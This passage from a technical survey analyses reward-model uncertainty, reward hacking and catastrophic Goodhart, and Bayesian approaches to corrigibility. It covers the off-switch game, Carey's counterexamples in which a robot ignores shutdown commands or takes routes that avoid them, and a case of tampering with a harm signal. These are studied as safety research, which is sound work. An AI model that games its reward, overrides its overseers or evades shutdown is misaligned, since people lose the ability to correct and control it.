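Three rules that people already used for combining the scores of an ensemble follow from the formula. As $\beta\to\infty$ the adversary cannot afford to change anything, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta\to0$ changes are free, the adversary puts all its probability on the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ is the minimum over the ensemble. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

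$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, a measure of skew. Cutting the series off after the variance gives the penalty $\mu-k\sigma^2$ with $k=1/(2\beta)$.

The cut can matter a lot. Suppose a suspicious response scores 5 under eight of ten posterior samples and −1 under the other two. The mean is 3.8 and the variance is 5.76.

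| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −25.00 |

At $\beta=1$ the variance penalty is too mild because it ignores the skew towards low scores. At $\beta=0.5$ it gives a value below −1, lower than any of the ten scores. The exact formula can also fail when there are few samples. If 2% of the plausible weight settings give a response a terrible score, five samples will miss all of them about 90% of the time, and the terrible score will then have no effect on the result.

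The variance penalty becomes a standard-deviation penalty if the adversary's KL divergence from the posterior is capped at $\epsilon$ instead of penalized. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same identity to uncertainty about an agent's environment and also treats this capped version. For a Gaussian posterior, the worst-case expected value is $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. A penalty of two standard deviations therefore protects against every distribution within a KL divergence of 2 from the posterior.

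Neither derivation determines how much protection a designer should use. Hahami and colleagues get $k=1/(2\beta)$ by giving the adversary the same $\beta$ as the KL penalty on the policy. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two values need not be equal.

### The same formula with a plus sign

Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule, and this derivation looks more Bayesian than the first. It uses a standard way of treating reinforcement learning as inference. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, and suppose that a response with reward $r$ counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Since $r$ is uncertain, average that probability over the posterior. Then apply Bayes' rule, with the original language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior over responses:

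$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the optimal policy for an effective reward of $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Because the exponential function is convex, the effective reward is never less than the mean, and uncertainty now makes a response more attractive. For a Gaussian posterior, the effective reward is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

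The earlier pair of invented responses had means of 7 and 3 and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the worst-case rule scores them 2.5 and 2.9, so the safer response ranks higher. The inference rule scores them 11.5 and 3.1. An agent that maximizes expected reward uses the means, 7 and 3. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derives this rule for any risk-neutral decision maker, who needs the posterior only for averaging and has no reason to penalize its spread.

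All three rules use the same posterior but reflect different attitudes to risk, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine. Defending an uncertainty penalty therefore requires a separate argument for caution, for instance that the posterior is probably wrong or that a hacked response does more harm than a good one does good.

The plus sign is legitimate when the goal is exploration. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward so that an agent explores efficiently, and *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) extends the method to policy gradients. If such an agent overrates an action, it tries the action, observes a poor reward and corrects its estimate. A language model trained against a frozen reward model gets no such correction. A high $\sigma$ could therefore reasonably be treated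 as a reason to show a response to annotators and as a reason against reinforcing it.

### Variances that are wrong by a constant factor

The worst-case penalty is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so if the computed variance is $c$ times what it should be, the penalty is too. The standard-deviation form is a little less sensitive to this error, since its penalty is off by a factor of $\sqrt c$.

In the example with $\beta=1$, the suspicious response has a variance of 9 and a penalty of 4.5. With a cold posterior at $T=0.01$, the variance would be 0.09 and the penalty 0.045, so the suspicious response would win by almost four points. Raising the adversary's penalty coefficient from 1 to 100 would produce exactly the same policy.

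Tuning $k$ can correct such a factor even if the designer doesn't know about it. Hahami and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why tuned variance penalties have worked on ensembles. If so, those successes are weaker evidence than they seem that the variances were right. Fixing $k$ at $1/(2\beta)$ removes a parameter but requires the variance to be correct in absolute terms.

### Errors that all judges share

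An adversary penalized for KL divergence from the posterior can only move probability between scores that the posterior allows. If every posterior sample overrates a response by the same amount, reweighting the samples leaves that error unchanged. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out the consequences for a panel of $J$ judges, which may be reward models or language models asked to grade answers.

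They write judge $j$'s score for a response as $q+b_j+e_j$, where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is a constant for the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. The constants do not affect which response wins. In the simplest case the error has a shared part and a private part, $e_j=c+u_j$, all independent of each other. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel mean, and suppose that the judges have the same constant. Then

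$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared part of the error, $c$, stays at full size in the panel mean and adds nothing to the disagreement among panel members. Private errors cause that disagreement, but they mostly cancel in the mean.

Better statistical analysis of the scores can't recover $c$. For any function $h$ of the response that averages zero, replacing the true quality $q$ with $q+h$ and every error $e_j$ with $e_j-h$ leaves each score $q+b_j+e_j$ unchanged. The disagreement among the scores is therefore also unchanged, but the panel's shared error has changed by $h$.

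For example, let $h$ be a preference for length. In one world, people like long answers and the judges have learned this correctly. In another, people don't care about length and every judge overrates it. The judges give identical scores in both worlds, so telling the worlds apart requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

Outside evidence has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that when one measures the judges against a noisy standard, such as a gold reward model, independent noise in the standard looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Two standards with independent errors would fix this in principle. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models from different families, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If a gold reward model has the same bias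 as the judges, subtracting its scores hides the bias.

### How search increases the damage

Now let the system generate $K$ responses and return the one with the highest panel mean. Write $z_k$ for the panel's error on response $k$, and assume that these errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some variance $v$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k}\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

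The best choice of $\lambda$ gives the bound $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from the constant for the prompt, the panel overrates the selected response by at most this much on average. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ responses, is at most twice this bound.

With Gaussian errors, $v$ is the variance of the panel's mean error. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $v$ is $\sigma_e^2\big(\tfrac1J+\tfrac{J-1}{J}\rho\big)$ and the expected disagreement is $\sigma_e^2\,\tfrac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$. Here are the values for five judges and $K=100$.

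| Error correlation | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.40\,\sigma_e^2$ | $0.60\,\sigma_e^2$ | $2.35\,\sigma_e$ |
| 0.9 | $0.08\,\sigma_e^2$ | $0.92\,\sigma_e^2$ | $2.91\,\sigma_e$ |

Raising the correlation cuts the disagreement to a fifth and raises the bound by almost a quarter. A penalty proportional to disagreement would therefore shrink by the same factor as the disagreement, even though it should grow. Adding judges wouldn't help much either, since at a correlation of 0.9 an unlimited panel would lower the bound only from 2.91 to 2.88.

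The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so going from 100 responses to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 1.4. It is also loose: in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which covered 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and $K$, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it and the loss in quality never exceeded 12%. But the bound assumes that the errors keep the same tails throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that the tail condition still holds given what the search has already found. They say that this condition can fail when a policy is trained against the judges, which is where reward hacking is most serious.

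Judges on real panels share much of their error. In one of their audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, though the noise problem just described could inflate that figure. In another, with five judges, 32 candidate answers and 120 mathematics problems, an uncertainty penalty selected a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the plain mean 10.0%, a difference of one problem. The generator was a very small model that got only 3% of its attempts right, so this result is weak evidence about stronger ones. Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found some errors that every reward model in an ensemble made.

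### Samples from one posterior

Samples $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_J$ from the posterior of a single reward model can play the role of the judges. The error of each sample splits in the same way:

$$r_{\theta_j}(y)-r^*(y)=\underbrace{\mu(y)-r^*(y)}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{r_{\theta_j}(y)-\mu(y)}_{\text{private}}.$$

Part of the analogy is exact. Given the data, the private parts are independent draws with variance $\sigma^2(y)$, so disagreement between samples estimates the posterior variance. Drawing more samples makes that estimate more precise but does not reduce the shared part.

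The identification limit also applies here, with one restriction. The posterior depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the data, so a change $h$ in the true reward does not affect the posterior if $h$ is zero on every response that people labelled. If the labellers share a bias, the posterior can stay the same even when $h$ is nonzero on those responses.

The analogy breaks down because a correct Bayesian model links the size of the shared error $c$ to the disagreement between samples, and a panel of judges has no such link. If the prior and the likelihood are right, the true reward behaves like one more independent draw from the posterior. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) uses this fact to analyse agents that choose each action with the probability that it is the best one. This fact also implies that the shared error has an expected square of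 exactly $\sigma^2(y)$ and that the errors of any two samples have a correlation of one half.

The first row of the five-judge table therefore shows a correct posterior. In the second row, the shared error has nine times the variance of the private error, so the posterior mean is typically off by three posterior standard deviations. A designer who sees only the samples can't tell which row applies, because a small spread could mean either that the model's answer is accurate or that its prior has ruled out the right one.

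A second difference is that Afrin and Shihab average errors over the responses to a prompt, while the Bayesian guarantee averages over the true rewards that the prior and data allow. If the prior is correct, the posterior mean doesn't overstate the selected response's reward on average, however large $K$ is, for the reason given for the thirty options. But in deployment there is one true reward and a great many responses, so the designer can't average over the other possible rewards.

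Samples from one posterior also have more in common than most panels of model judges, which can come from different companies and have different architectures and training data. Posterior samples always share a prior, a likelihood and a dataset, and if the posterior covers only a few added weights, they share nearly all of the network's features too. The posterior variance does not include any uncertainty about these shared parts.

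Russo and Van Roy bound the expected regret of an agent with a wrong prior, where regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Its expected regret is at most what it would be if the prior were right, multiplied by the largest ratio of the correct prior density to the one the agent used. If each weight really has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior assumes 0.1, the ratio is unbounded, so there is no guarantee. If the true standard deviation is 0.1 and the prior assumes 1, the ratio is 10 for one weight, which is tolerable, but $10^{1000}$ for a thousand weights. A prior that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow, but for a neural network the bound gives no useful guarantee in either case.

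### Errors with heavy tails

The $\sqrt{\log K}$ bound assumed that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what happens when they are more common, building on a result in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023). The learned reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$.

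If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the original language model, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. The construction raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least $c$ to the average, roughly speaking, and costs about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$$

in KL divergence. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases.

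Suppose the reward $U$ satisfies $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$ under the original model. Making rewards above 1,000 happen 1% of the time raises the average by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of 0.15. Making rewards above 100,000 happen 0.01% of the time raises the average by the same amount and requires a divergence of only 0.0024. With a Gaussian reward of variance 1, a gain of 15 would require at least 112. If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true utility is light-tailed, the policy is almost identical to the original model and no more useful, but its measured reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty can't prevent it because the divergence is so small.

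When the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true utility, weakening the KL penalty provably raises utility without limit. This result depends on independence. In one counterexample, responses of middling quality have Gaussian errors and all others have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but strong selection chooses only middling responses, because only their errors can raise the measured reward high enough. An accurate posterior variance would help here, because it would be large for exactly the responses that have errors.

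Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that reward models at the time did not have heavy tails. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized reward model, looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, although the results on random strings were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised KL divergence by about 13 and reward by about 0.02. This evidence covers two reward models and one search method, and it concerns the tails of the score, not of the error. Reward hacking also happens with light-tailed rewards, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true utility.

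A Gaussian posterior rules out heavy tails in advance. The probability of an error more than five standard deviations upwards is about 0.00003% under a Gaussian, but 0.16% under a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. Among 10,000 responses, we would expect 16 such errors instead of practically none, and best-of-$n$ sampling would tend to select them. The exact worst-case formula also breaks down if the posterior has a heavy lower tail, because $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ is then infinite and the effective reward is minus infinity for every $\beta$, while the Gaussian version still gives an ordinary-looking number.

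Errors can be heavy-tailed across responses even if each response's posterior is correctly Gaussian. In one example from the *AISC team report*, each error is Gaussian, with a standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution. The pooled errors have a heavy tail, and options with the very highest proxy values turn out worse on average than options with moderately high ones. A guard could correct for this if it had each option's standard deviation, but not if it assigned a similar $\sigma$ to all of them, as a narrow prior tends to do outside the training data.

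Several repairs address the tail directly. Hahami and colleagues suggest penalizing by a low quantile of the posterior, which stays finite under heavy tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail of the scores for each prompt and uses it to choose between optimistic and pessimistic selection, though one can't tell from the scores alone how much of that tail is error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead compares the rank of a score with true utility inside a fixed pool of candidates, which requires labels from outside the reward model. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward makes catastrophic Goodhart impossible, but bounding is a problem when large values are real. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a clipped profit has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

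## Theory: agents that are uncertain about their own objective

A designer can build an agent that treats its objective as unknown and maximizes expected value over all possible objectives, instead of adding an uncertainty penalty to a score. Caution should then follow from expected-value reasoning, because an agent that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Several theorems are of this kind, and nearly all of them assume a prior that contains the truth.

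### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot considering an action whose value to a person, $U$, it does not know. It can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational person allows the action exactly when $U\ge0$, so the robot's incentive to wait is

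$$G=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's belief gives some weight to both signs of $U$. Suppose the robot gives 80% to $U=10$ and 20% to $U=-20$. Acting is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8, because the person blocks the action when $U=-20$. If the robot gives only 2% to $U=-20$, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.8. At 0% the two are equal, and the robot has no reason to wait.

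A small incentive disappears as soon as people make mistakes. The table uses a Gaussian belief with mean 1 and compares a rational person with one who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Incentive to wait, rational person | Incentive to wait, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.306 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.046 |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | −0.050 |

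The robot in the last two rows overrides the person. A cold posterior with $T=0.01$ would move a robot from the first row to the last without changing its estimate of the action's value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and the belief is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

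$$G=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The variance multiplies the benefit of deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result in a different version of the game: if the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The set-up assumes that nature draws $U$ from a distribution $P(U)$ and that the robot's initial belief is the same $P(U)$, so the robot's prior is correct. If the person is rational, $G\ge0$ holds for any belief, because $G$ is computed from the robot's own expectations. But the assumption is needed to show that the robot's decision is good for the person. Suppose 20% of such actions are really harmful, the robot believes 2% are, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot expects 9.29 from waiting and 9.4 from acting, so it acts.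 Acting is really worth 4 on average, and waiting would have been worth 7.4.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. Extra variance made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

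### Learning from orders with the wrong features

The off-switch game takes the robot's belief as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the robot has to form its belief from a person's orders. Each action has a vector of features $\phi$ and a reward $\theta^\top\phi$, and only the person knows $\theta$. The robot sees each order, updates its estimate of $\theta$, and decides whether to obey.

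Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its posterior mean of $\theta$ does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. The average is over the robot's posterior, so it describes real performance only if that posterior is right. They also prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. One direction of the proof needs the posterior mean to converge to the true $\theta$, and for that step they assume the prior puts non-zero mass on that value.

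A missing feature breaks this assumption. In one of their examples, three actions have features $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. No $\theta$ makes the middle action the single best one, so the robot never carries out an order to take it. Suppose there is a third feature, risk, which is 1 for the outer actions and 0 for the middle one. A person who cares mainly about risk would sensibly order the middle action, but a robot whose model omits risk would disobey every time.

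Their simulations, with robots that used the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta$, show the same pattern. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but eventually reached the best possible performance. This is an argument for erring toward too many features rather than too few.

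Using a prior can also make a robot more sensitive to errors in its assumptions about how random a person's orders are. The likelihood of an order depends only on $\theta$ divided by a parameter that measures this randomness. If the robot has the wrong value for the parameter, its maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta$ is rescaled, but its choices stay the same. A robot that uses the posterior mean may choose differently, because the prior fixes the scale of $\theta$, and the wrong value changes how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

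### Carey's counterexamples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a robot is uncertain about its objective and still ignores a shutdown command. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework for robots that learn a person's reward function while helping that person. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot computes the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$ instead.

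The faulty robot rates the risky action above 1 for both values of $\theta$, so no order can change its choice. In half of the faulty cases $\theta$ is 1 and the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. Its prior over $\theta$ is correct and as uncertain as it can be. The error is in the formula, which the robot treats as certain, so every sample from its posterior would contain the same mistake.

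Carey points out that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the formula is right but the robot's prior probability for $\theta=1$ is $p$. The robot takes the risky action unless its probability for $\theta=1$ rises above 1/52. If the person gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time, one order to play safe multiplies the odds on $\theta=1$ by 199, so the robot obeys only if $p$ was above about 1 in 10,000. If $p$ is one in a million, a second order with an independent chance of error would be enough. If $p$ is zero, no number of orders is enough.

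The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume the robot has the correct posterior. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists calibrated uncertainty about the objective among the conditions for deference and cites Carey on what happens without it.

### Inverse reward design

Designers also make mistakes when they write a reward function by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote down, $w$ the intended weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in that environment, then

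$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\gamma\,w^\top\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how good the designer is at this and $Z(w)$ sums the numerator's exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava feature is zero under every reward the designer could have written, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and $Z(w)$. Given the other weights, the lava weight keeps its prior distribution, like a reward model's weights in directions that the training data never cover. The robot plans for the worst case among a set of posterior samples, so it avoids lava if at least one sample makes lava bad.

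Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their test in a grid world called Lavaland and measured how often a robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava that the designer had never needed to think about. In a version meant to model reward hacking, two sensors gave matching readings on all the training terrain, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. In both versions, the robot entered lava more often when it followed the written reward literally than when it used inverse reward design.

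The method also helped when the robot had only 50-dimensional raw observations and no feature for lava. It did worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter. If one action's features are all set to zero, its reward is zero under every sampled reward function, so the robot chooses it unless the alternative is better under every sample. The best reported results came from using the average behaviour in the training environment as the zero point.

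All this depends on the prior. If it gives lava only a small chance of being bad, lava may be bad in none of the posterior samples. The paper says that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation to it. In its example, a robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, and its reward is linear in those values. If lava's colour is halfway between the target's and dirt's, every set of weights that gives the target 1 and dirt 0.1 gives lava 0.55. The samples then all agree on lava's reward, and the worst-case planner prefers lava to dirt.

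### Pessimistic agents

Two further guarantees rest on a fact about how Bayes' rule treats the true model. Suppose the agent has a countable set of models, and the true one has prior weight $w^*$. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by $p^*(z)/\bar p(z)$, where $p^*$ is the true model's prediction and $\bar p$ is the average prediction under the current posterior. The reciprocal of the weight is multiplied by $\bar p(z)/p^*(z)$, and since the data come from $p^*$,

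$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p^*}\!\left[\frac{\bar p(z)}{p^*(z)}\right]\le\sum_z\bar p(z)\le1.$$

The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight therefore doesn't grow on average. By a standard inequality, the probability that the weight ever falls below $\delta w^*$ is then at most $\delta$. This step requires the prior to include the true model. If $w^*=0$, the bound guarantees only that the weight never falls below zero.

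Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this fact to analyse an idealized agent. The agent selects its most probable models until they cover a fraction $m$ of the posterior, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It hands control to a mentor if that worst-case value is zero or if the mentor seems likely to do much better. Over time, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less often.

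The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has never happened, including catastrophes the designers have not thought of. For each such event, consider a model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no data can distinguish this model from the truth, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. As long as the agent includes this model in its worst case, causing $E$ has a value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If the model's prior weight is $w_E$, then

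$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-m}{w_E}.$$

Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as $c_E\,w^*$, with $c_E=w_E/w^*$. For a given $c_E$, the bound on the failure probability doubles each time the true model's prior weight halves. With $m=0.99999$, the theorem guarantees 99% safety if $w_E$ is 0.001, 90% if it is 0.0001, and nothing if it is 0.00001. If a model's prior weight halves with each bit of its description, a 100-bit model has a weight of about $10^{-30}$, and a 99% guarantee would require $m$ to be within about $10^{-32}$ of 1.

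### A Bayesian oracle that blocks actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an oracle, separate from the agent, that estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Averaging over the posterior isn't enough for a guarantee, since the correct theory may have only a minority of the posterior probability. The oracle therefore looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

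If observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually dominates the posterior. From then on, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability assigns harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does. But the result doesn't establish how much data this takes.

An agent's actions change what it observes, so its data are usually not independent. In this case, the oracle keeps every theory whose posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of the theories ranked at or above it, and uses the highest harm probability in this set. If $\alpha<\delta w^*$, where $w^*$ is the true theory's prior weight, this is an upper bound on the true harm probability at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005 if $w^*$ is 1%, and below $5\times10^{-8}$ if it is one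 in a million. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.0005, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% when $w^*$ is 1% to 50% at 0.1% and zero at 0.05%. The designer doesn't know $w^*$, so can't tell how much confidence a given $\alpha$ guarantees.

A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more theories, and with enough of them, at least one will predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that "explodes" if a reward is too high. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the oracle rejected almost every action, and when it was close to 1, explosions were frequent. The prior was uniform over 1,024 possible reward vectors and the true one was drawn from the same distribution, so the experiment tested this trade-off only with a correct prior. Even then, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005.

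If the truth is outside the set of theories and the data are independent, the bound covers only the harm that the closest theories predict. Those theories may fit all the data so far and still be wrong about an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list removing the requirement for a single correct theory as an open problem.

### Wider priors

A prior can be made so broad that it must contain the truth, but it then gives each model very little weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest a prior over all computable environments, which they say would make it innocuous to assume that the prior contains the truth.

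*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reduces this penalty. Its agent uses a prior over all computable environments in which rewards can be as low as $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. When its expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The bounds on its performance depend on the prior weight $w^*$ through $\ln(1/w^*)$ instead of $1/w^*$, so a weight of $2^{-100}$ contributes a factor of about 69 instead of $10^{30}$.

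The safety theorem doesn't involve $w^*$. If $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the optimizing part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The guarantee holds because the prior always includes programs that match the history so far and predict disaster from now on. A neural network with a Gaussian prior over its weights has no such guarantee.

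The drawback is now the size of $L$. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ of at least about $10^{30}$, up to the constant, and the bound on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$. The agent is also not computable, avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and is only as safe as its mentors.

Giving the truth some prior probability may not prevent catastrophes when learning is dangerous. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested agents on a choice between two arms. In risky worlds, the arm that usually gave a higher reward sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a catastrophe rate of 4%, while one that gave risky worlds a prior probability of 1% had a rate of 65%. An agent that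 planned for the worst case over safe and risky worlds, instead of assigning them probabilities, also had a rate of 4%. When 99% of worlds were safe, however, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

### Human corrections as further data

Another reply is that people can correct a bad prior by supplying more evidence. Cohen and Hutter note that if a mentor controls the agent for a while first, the posterior after that period can serve as a new prior with much more weight on the true model. This lowers the weight of models that the mentor's experience contradicts, but models that differ from the true model only in situations the mentor avoids keep their weight relative to it.

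Corrections can also be uninformative. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a person whose action is optimal under both the true goal and a wrong one. However rational the person is, the robot's belief in the true goal stays below 1 after seeing the action. If that action is the only optimal one under both goals, the belief stays at the prior. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if a correction concerns a concept the agent cannot represent, the agent will treat it as noise or as an isolated exception.

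Bengio and colleagues describe a case that is close to reward hacking. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm occurred, and under another, it means that harm was recorded. While the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the prior ratio. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. A cautious oracle can still keep both theories in its set of candidates and try to block the first act of tampering, but only if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

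Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first several orders and checks, for each one, whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have led it to obey. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is well below one, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In their simulations, with ten initial orders, the test improved performance when features were missing and did not reduce it in the long run when none were. Carey responds with an example of a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The model predicts the person's orders perfectly, so the robot passes the test and then always performs the bad action.

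### Caution that does not depend on the posterior

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify. In the game with the sign error, hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown commands restores a positive expected value of 0.9, because the person asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. The module has to work even if the prior and the reward function are both wrong.

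The rest of the robot must also have no incentive to bypass the module. In another of Carey's games, the faulty robot takes a route on which nobody can give it a shutdown command. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes correct robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour slightly lowers its reward, but fails if the detour raises it even slightly.

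More recent work also tries to secure obedience without uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utility functions guarantees that an agent accepts shutdown in a one-round off-switch game where neither side sees everything. It defines a working switch by what happens after the person presses it, so the agent still needs to model those effects correctly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an agent should ask for oversight and when a person should provide it, without having the agent learn the person's reward function.

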